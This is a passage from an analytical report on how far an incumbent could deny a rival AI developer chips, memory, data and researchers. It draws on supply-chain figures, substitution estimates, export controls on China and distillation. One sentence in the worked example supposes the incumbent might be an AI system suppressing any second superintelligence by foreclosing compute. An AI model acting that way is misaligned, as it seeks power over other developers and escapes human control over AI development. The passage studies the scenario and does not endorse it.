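Construction schedules partly support these claims. A new $13 billion SK Hynix plant is expected to start up only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. HBM supply can grow sooner if makers convert lines from ordinary memory. A Samsung executive expected HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, which would hurt PC and phone buyers.

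The market researcher TrendForce disagrees with the suppliers. In its main scenario, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, memory prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall by 2028. TrendForce thinks demand will weaken because expensive memory has discouraged people from buying electronics and Chinese cloud companies have begun to order less. Factories begun in response to the shortage should also open by 2028. The head of the PC maker Acer accuses memory companies of hyping the shortage to protect their margins.

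The suppliers have a motive to predict a long shortage, since a customer who fears one until 2030 will sign a long contract more readily. But they also know their own building schedules better than anyone else. Both sides may be partly right, because TrendForce's forecast depends mainly on demand and the suppliers' on capacity. A newcomer without a contract will probably have to wait at least a year, and perhaps four, before it can buy freely. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, so there may not be much left for a newcomer even if prices fall early.

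### Chip designers and the chips already in use

Chip design is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. A developer can use chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, though each needs its own software work. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, around three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own chips, called TPUs, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia.

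Nvidia gets about half of its data-center revenue from four or five customers, by its own account as reported by Epoch AI. It has good reason to want more customers, particularly because two of the biggest cloud companies design competing chips. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to help an incumbent reduce the number of buyers.

Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest providers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own hardly any of the hardware they use, and most of the companies they rent from also run their own AI laboratories.

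Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their manufacture. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps the equivalent of 12 to 16 million was running, since installation takes time. Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that these two companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

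Other owners hold the remaining 29%, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much compute five of the top developers were using in December 2025, from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. So if all five of the biggest owners turned a rival away, the other owners would still have more than nine times what SpaceXAI was using. This somewhat overstates what a rival could get, because much of the 5.8 million is in China, busy with other work, or spread over clusters too small for a large training run, and the total includes SpaceXAI's own chips. Even so, an incumbent would need far more than five companies to refuse the rival.

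Some of those owners would be glad to sell. SpaceXAI rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, both direct competitors. A developer with idle chips evidently doesn't always withhold them to hurt a rival.

The table gives the position at each step for a small rival. Most of the blocking numbers are judgements based on the figures above.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Blocking number | How soon more supply could come |
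|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML | 1, for new factories only | Decades for a second maker |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | 1, or 2–3 after a redesign | Sooner by outbidding phone makers; years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 1 | At least fourfold growth in the two years to 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3, or 0 while all are sold out | Between late 2027 and 2030 |
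| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | About 4 | About 4 months from wafer to shipped chip for an existing design |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller owners | Probably dozens | Weeks to months after chips arrive |

An incumbent would have trouble using the layers with the fewest suppliers against a single rival. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them through server makers to cloud companies, which rent them to developers. If TSMC refused to supply Nvidia, nearly every developer would be cut off, very likely including the incumbent. To stop one developer, an incumbent has to act through the cloud companies, and there are many of them. The layers with the fewest suppliers suit an incumbent that has already secured its own supply and wants to keep out newcomers in general, or a whole country.

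### Public text, private records and paid feedback

The bulk text for pre-training comes largely from the public web, which has millions of publishers. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, mostly from such sources. An incumbent could persuade some websites to block a rival's web crawlers, but others would carry similar text, and many people already have copies. In practice, an incumbent could not persuade enough publishers to cut off a rival's supply.

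Private archives, such as a publisher's back catalogue or a company's internal records, each have one owner, but a rival rarely needs a specific archive and can license another.

A chatbot's owner usually keeps its user logs, which record what people ask the chatbot and how they respond to its answers. An incumbent can refuse to share its own logs without anyone else's agreement, so the blocking number for any particular log is one.

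Developers buy human feedback and training tasks from specialist companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, or hire experts directly. There are few of these vendors, but they recruit from the general market for skilled work. Even if an incumbent signed exclusive contracts with all of them, a rival could still advertise for doctors, lawyers and programmers.

Whether all this amounts to a barrier to entry is a matter of dispute. The case that it doesn't comes from Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, written at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. They argue as follows:

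- Newcomers can scrape the web, use open datasets, license copyrighted works or buy from data brokers, and investors will lend them the money.
- Owners of data gain by selling it to large and small developers alike.
- The right data matters more than the amount, and better algorithms have often beaten bigger databases.
- Synthetic data, which software generates, can fill some of the gaps.

Their best evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4 lost its lead. In September 2023 it was well ahead of the alternatives from Google and Meta, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models that surpassed it.

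The opposing case is that closed data lets incumbents keep their lead. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists data among four chokepoints that large technology companies can use against smaller ones, along with computing resources, access to models, and product distribution. The US Federal Trade Commission has made a related argument, which Abbott and Marar describe in order to rebut. Developers have already used much of the good public text, and a growing share of new text comes from AI models and can degrade a model trained on it. As the public supply runs down, private data becomes more valuable, and the companies with the most users have the most of it.

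Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays entry and leaves consumers worse off than they would be if the government stepped in. That test may suit a competition authority, but it doesn't suit this report, because an incumbent that delays a rival by six months has achieved its aim whether or not consumers are harmed.

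The evidence supports Abbott and Marar on public text. Seventeen laboratories could hardly have overtaken GPT-4 if its training text had been out of their reach. But GPT-4 was twenty months old by then, and the result is weaker evidence about the newest models, which depend more on feedback and tasks. Abbott and Marar's own figures suggest that user logs are concentrated. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. If logs are roughly proportional to use, three companies held almost nine tenths of them.

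If a rival can replace those logs with feedback it pays for, their concentration hardly matters. Many laboratories have succeeded after starting with few or no users, which suggests that rivals can replace the logs, at least well enough to come close to the frontier.

Another problem with foreclosing someone else's data is that the owner loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer. A chip supplier in a shortage can sell the same chips to the next customer instead, but a data owner could have sold the same archive to both.

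### How many people can build a frontier model

Even the size of the supply of researchers is uncertain. Barnett gives no number, but says the population able to advance the frontier meaningfully is "currently relatively small", citing a 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues that proposes an international agreement to restrain AI. Any count would depend on whether it included only the people who invent new methods or also the engineers who keep a large training run going.

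The exact number of capable researchers matters less for foreclosure than one might expect, because each one decides separately whether to work for a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people in the world are good enough and a rival needs 200 of them. The incumbent has to keep 4,801 away from it. If only 1,000 people are good enough, the incumbent still has to keep 801 away. A small pool makes researchers expensive, but the incumbent has few people to deal with only if the rival needs most of the pool.

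Researchers are grouped by employer, which helps the incumbent a little because it can acquire much of a team in one negotiation. In a deal the OECD discusses, Microsoft hired key staff from the AI developer Inflection and licensed its technology. The British competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but was unlikely to reduce competition substantially. However, an incumbent can't stop the people it hires from resigning later, or their former colleagues from starting again.

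The seventeen laboratories that overtook GPT-4 must each have had enough capable people to do it, so the world had at least seventeen competent teams by late 2024. They were not all American. Corrigan notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have released models that rival American ones. Matching a twenty-month-old model is easier than leading the field, because others have published much of the method by then, so probably fewer than seventeen teams could lead, while more than seventeen could follow closely.

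In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market at a lower cost than several could, because fixed costs are high and data, computing power and talent are limited. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

The same episode gives some idea of how fast new supply appears. It took fourteen months to go from one clear leader to seventeen laboratories that had passed GPT-4. A doctorate takes about five years, so most of the people involved must already have had relevant training and learned the rest on the job, for which they needed chips to practise on. An incumbent that restricts compute therefore also slows the training of new researchers, whereas hiring researchers away does not reduce the number of chips.

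### Ranking the inputs by concentration

Compute is by far the most concentrated of the three inputs. One company dominates two of its indispensable layers, three companies make its memory, and new memory plants take years to build. Compute's lead over data and talent is much smaller when a rival can rent existing chips.

Talent ranks second of the three inputs. It is hard to control where thousands of researchers choose to work, but experienced researchers take longer to replace than most data, and a few employers already have many of them. Talent's rank is less certain than the other two because nobody can say with confidence how many researchers there are.

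The supply of data is the least concentrated of the three, except for user logs. These are the only input an incumbent can withhold from rivals without a supplier's agreement.

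## What a rival denied chips can use instead

The concentration of compute helps an incumbent much less if a rival can replace the chips it is denied. The rival could put more researchers on each experiment, adopt methods that need less computing, combine small groups of chips in different places, or use worse chips. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can replace chips, but the main attempt produced two opposite answers.

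### Researchers in place of chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips. That depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which an incumbent would also need to know to judge whether a rival denied chips could use more research labour instead. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of data on headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

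They assumed that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. In that case

ln(*K* / *H*) = *σ* × ln(*w* / *r*) + a constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* the number of staff, *w* the wage, *r* the price of compute and *σ* the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 in their first specification, which means that firms replaced labour with compute very readily. Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the model they want to improve. It counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing a firm's research compute by the compute used to train its frontier models. This gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are used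 in fixed proportions.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth but the frontier model takes a hundred times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the period, wages made up a shrinking share of the firms' spending. If the other input is raw compute, firms shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If the other input is frontier experiments, firms spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

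The two estimates imply very different costs for an incumbent. In the earlier case, a one-year project has half its budget in chips, which become ten times as expensive. With an elasticity of 2.58, the cost function gives a delay of about six months, so a denial with a net cost of $1 billion costs about $160 million per month of delay. With an elasticity of zero, the delay is 54 months, as before, and each month costs $19 million.

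Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. In the second specification, this fixes the number of frontier experiments at one third throughout, so the data cannot show what firms do when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

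The first specification is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. One alternative calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but the difference is decisive for foreclosure, because no rival can manage without chips at an elasticity of 1 or less. The data also come from years in which compute kept getting cheaper, and firms buying more chips as the price falls doesn't show what they would do without any. Taken literally, 2.58 implies that a rival could lose all its chips and pay only 55% more, which cannot be right.

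A year later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues also found the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

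Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. (This seems inconsistent with the ratio Whitfill and Wu used, though the definitions may differ.) Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. A rival that already knew which experiments would succeed could therefore build the same model with perhaps a tenth of the compute. It could learn some of this from publications and some by hiring people who had worked on the original model, so experienced researchers are a better substitute for chips than the same number of clever newcomers.

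Thinking harder about each experiment also helps, at least when an AI system does the thinking. *TasteVal* (2026) gave research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a further version, the model had to keep generating text while its experiments ran, and it commonly predicted results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. The more the model reasoned, the higher its "compute multiplier", which expresses the value of its research as extra computing power. But the model's reasoning also runs on chips, so an incumbent that denies a rival chips takes away much of this substitute too.

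Losing access to chips could matter more as AI systems take over research. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Compute would then supply most of the research labour, so a rival without chips would be short of labour as well as compute, and would have only its human staff and any AI labour it could rent.

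### Getting more from each chip

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. People usually call this algorithmic progress, though it includes better data as well as better algorithms. It works like a larger stock of chips:

effective compute = efficiency × actual compute

If efficiency triples, a developer can build last year's model with a third of the operations. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times less compute a year for a fixed capability. Four estimates, the first of them below that range, show how much the figures vary:

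- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and arrives at about 3 times a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all training, including the stages after pre-training. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.
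- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score.

Part of the spread comes from poor data. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and one capability is hard to follow for long because models reach the top of a benchmark within a few years. Some researchers draw a line through a handful of models, which has produced results as implausible as 30,000 times a year. Even with more elaborate statistics, it is difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute if the same developers have both. Ho says that correcting for this might make the growth rate in one of his own papers as much as nine times slower.

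The estimates also measure different things. A figure for pre-training leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have recently made much of their progress. MIRI's figure measures catching up, and a follower can take shortcuts that a leader can't, such as training on the leader's outputs. MIRI's figure also depends on subjective weights, because progress was slower at some capability levels than at others. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that the slopes at several levels imply 16 to 26 times a year. The reader thought even this overestimated real catch-up, because it relies on benchmark scores, but that 3 times a year was too low.

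The higher figures are probably more relevant to a rival that has lost access to chips, because it is trying to reproduce something that already exists. But those figures don't show how fast the rival could do this if the leader stopped publishing and kept its models private.

Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of the gain. He points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories. Ho finds the argument persuasive, especially for synthetic data, but isn't convinced by the numbers. If Beren is right, a rival can make up for missing chips by spending more on data, which is much harder than chips for an incumbent to deny.

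### Gains that appear only at scale

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that an efficiency gain is equally useful to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that the largest gains went to developers with the most compute.

One study began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. It removed or replaced the network's modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute was needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for changes the study had not tested, the total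 was below 100 times, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the period. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over those years might have been no more than 20-fold.

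A rival with few chips can still use the Transformer, so past discoveries like it don't put the rival further behind an incumbent that also uses them. But the next discovery may do little for a small model and a great deal for a large one, and a rival that tests it only on small models may discard it. Measured rates of progress also reflect both better methods and the growth in compute that made those methods effective. Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach's group a rate of progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. A rival would need five years to make up for a hundredfold shortage of compute at the higher rate, and more than eleven at the lower.

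There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Ho points out that the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, and those on LSTMs fewer than 10¹⁷, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found negligible changes in how performance scales with compute, although it relied on published models instead of controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment on data or later training, and their study stops in 2023. Ho, writing in early 2026, adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. The scale effect is probably real, since Gundlach and colleagues observed it directly in small models, but its size at the frontier is a guess.

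### A rival with a hundredth of the compute

Suppose an incumbent leaves its rival with 1% of the compute that frontier training takes today, and the rival's supply never grows. The rival learns every improvement in method as soon as anyone makes it. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, the rival reaches today's frontier after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *a*

years. The incumbent benefits from the same improvements and also adds chips. Gundlach and colleagues use a historical growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute behind notable models, which the table rounds to 4. The last column covers a rival whose compute grows just as quickly, so that it always has 1% of the incumbent's.

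| Efficiency gain per year | Time to today's frontier with a fixed supply | Incumbent's lead in effective compute by then | Lag if the rival always has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 33,000 times | 22 months |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1,600 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 480 times | 10 months |

The rival reaches the incumbent's earlier position, but by then the incumbent's lead has grown from 100 times to at least 480 times. Faster progress shortens the rival's wait but never brings the two level. The last row also favours the rival, because it applies a catch-up rate to the incumbent, which has nobody to catch up with. If the incumbent's efficiency grows more slowly, its lead in months will be different.

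Whether this counts as successful foreclosure depends on the incumbent's goal. A company that wants the best product can hold its position for as long as it keeps the chips. An incumbent that fears a particular capability in a rival's hands, as an AI system might fear any second superintelligence, delays the rival by one to four years in this example. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably be infeasible by the time anyone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

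The example also assumes that methods spread freely. If the incumbent keeps its discoveries secret, the rival has to rediscover them with a hundredth as many experiments. To keep them secret, the incumbent would have to prevent leaks through departing staff and published papers, which means controlling talent as well as compute.

### Training across many small sites

A rival that can't rent one large data center might use several small ones. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results before taking the next step. For the made-up model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, they would exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-a-second internet link would take 160 seconds, while the computation for the step might take ten.

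Distributed training gets around the slow link by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps and then sends only the total change. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, a site trains for 83 minutes and then sends for less than three. Compression can cut the traffic further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model usually learns a little less from each operation. In this simple version, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model and its working data, which might take twenty large chips for 100 billion parameters. Barnett therefore mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored sites as one possible defence.

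Public runs of this kind have been small by frontier standards. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That is about 6 × 10²² operations by the formula for training compute. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet by early 2026, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations. Meta had used roughly 4 × 10²⁵, about 80 times as much, for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If frontier training compute has grown fourfold a year since then, frontier runs in early 2026 used several hundred times as much as Covenant-72B.

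Sites with dedicated fiber between them should do better. China opened a test network in December 2025 that connects 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl is a vendor repeating a claim about a test facility, so this is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model that way.

Distributed training could let a rival combine clusters that are each too small for a large training run. The rival would then have many more possible suppliers, and an incumbent would have to persuade even more owners to refuse to supply it. The technique doesn't reduce the number of operations needed, and usually increases it. For now, it helps a rival build a modest model much more than it helps one match the frontier.

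### China under chip export controls

The largest real-world test of denial began in October 2022, when the United States barred exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the time, along with much of the equipment for making similar ones. Nvidia responded with slower versions that complied, and a year later the US government tightened the rules to cover those too. It also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, but relented that summer. Nvidia nevertheless sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

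China's main domestic chip supplier is Huawei, which cannot get the newest manufacturing processes and is short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory widens from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

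The difference is visible in individual data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and should grow to 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI put its computing capacity in November 2026 at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The H100-equivalent is a crude unit. It compares chips by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which leaves out differences in memory and software.

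Software is a serious weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software tools as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips where they can and accept higher costs where they can't. Domestic chips are already useful for running models, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have begun to train on them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, a Chinese developer can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though parameter count is a poor measure of how good a model is.

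Chinese industry gives mixed accounts of how much the controls matter. Geopolitechs reports a Huawei executive's claim that domestic chipmakers have largely overcome them, but Huawei is a chipmaker and has an interest in saying that customers no longer need its American competitor. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

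Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the two countries' chip output would suggest. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

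A small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of several months, particularly where the best models all score near the top of a benchmark. The estimated lag also depends on the method. Developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can compare it with the American model scoring just above it or the one just below, and that the two comparisons give different lags. Fitting smooth trends to both countries' scores, which scaling01 prefers, avoids the choice.

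In the worked example, a rival that always had 1% of the incumbent's compute would be 10 to 22 months behind. Chinese developers were seven months behind, so they must have had more than 1% of the Americans' compute, or better substitutes than the example allows, and probably both. They owned older Nvidia chips and could rent others abroad, and smugglers brought some chips into China. DeepSeek trained V3, its December 2024 model, on H800s, one of the slower chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. Training on the outputs of American models may also have saved Chinese developers compute.

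The lag is a poor measure of the shortage of compute because the estimate depends too much on the rate of algorithmic progress. On the example's assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fourfold disadvantage in compute if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and about a 25-fold disadvantage if it grows 60-fold.

No one can say how much of China's lag the chip controls caused. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how large the lag was before them. American developers also have far more money. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But the controls may have caused part of that revenue gap, since a company short of chips can't serve as many customers. The controls may also have delayed Chinese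 developers by more than the lag, because without the controls a Chinese developer might have taken the lead.

Several years of leaky controls on the best chips did not keep a large, well-funded rival from staying within about a year of the frontier. This is much weaker evidence about complete denial, or about a small company with no government behind it. The controls could also have a larger effect later, as stocks of older Nvidia chips wear out. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects China's shortage to become more acute as demand grows. It also calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. If those chips don't arrive and Chinese developers have to depend on Huawei, their position will be much closer to that of the rival with 1%, and the lag should grow towards the 10 to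 22 months in the table.

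## Existing AI models as a replacement for data and researchers

A rival that is short of chips can also use models that others have already trained. These models can write training examples, grade answers and produce code, which developers otherwise pay people to do. An incumbent therefore gains little by keeping experts or data vendors away from a rival that can still use a good model. If the incumbent owns the model, it can refuse access without paying any supplier, but it loses the rival's business, and the rival may find another company's model that works nearly as well.

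### How one model's answers become another's training data

One way to make and use synthetic data is distillation, which usually means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The term originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

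−Σ *p*(*x*) × ln *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) the student's. If the teacher gives "big" 60%, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%, the student learns from all three numbers. A paying customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes current practice as training on synthetic data. It works roughly like this:

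1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, sometimes with the teacher as the grader.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pre-training.
5. The student attempts new tasks, and further training makes its successful approaches more likely.

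In the last step, reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn from its own attempts rather than the teacher's. Interconnects notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore replaces much of the human writing and grading, but the developer still needs chips.

Generating training text with an existing model costs far less than paying experts to write it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Suppose an expert paid $50 an hour writes 1,000 tokens of worked solutions in that time. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would take four million hours and cost $200 million. A model priced at $15 per million tokens would produce the same number for $60,000.

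Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek's requests included grading, which human raters would otherwise do.

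In Interconnects, Lambert considers DeepSeek's total negligible but estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost $2 million to $6 million. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because customers pay as they go and don't need their own cluster. He also thinks it is far easier to get access to a forbidden model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

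### How much ability the student gains

DeepSeek published several students of R1, which it made by training existing Qwen models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
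| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The difference in size between R1 and its largest student is smaller than their total parameter counts suggest, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME, so distillation would appear to lose almost no performance if it were judged on MATH alone.

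Small student models also struggle with harder material in more recent experiments. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked answers from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on only questions and final answers. On MATH, a harder set, it scored between 12% and 16% with worked answers and 11% with final answers alone.

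The GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks. Meta reported about 78% for its own instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, so the starting score below 1% probably had as much to do with how the model laid out its answers as with its arithmetic. *The Distillation Game* also found that training the student on summaries of the teacher's reasoning helped, though less than training it on the full reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lets an owner weaken distillation but not stop it.

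*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them token by token. On the 2026 AIME, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored at most a tenth as high as the teacher on a single attempt. Distillation made students more likely to solve a problem in one try, but barely changed the set of problems they could solve in many tries. In two of the comparisons, more problems became unsolvable for the student than became solvable. These results show how distillation fails with very small students. A serious rival would train a much larger one, and the results don't show how close it could come to the teacher.

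Benchmarks may also miss part of what a student loses. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher on the main measure and still lack some of the teacher's other abilities. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at tasks that require recalling many facts. Even so, people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

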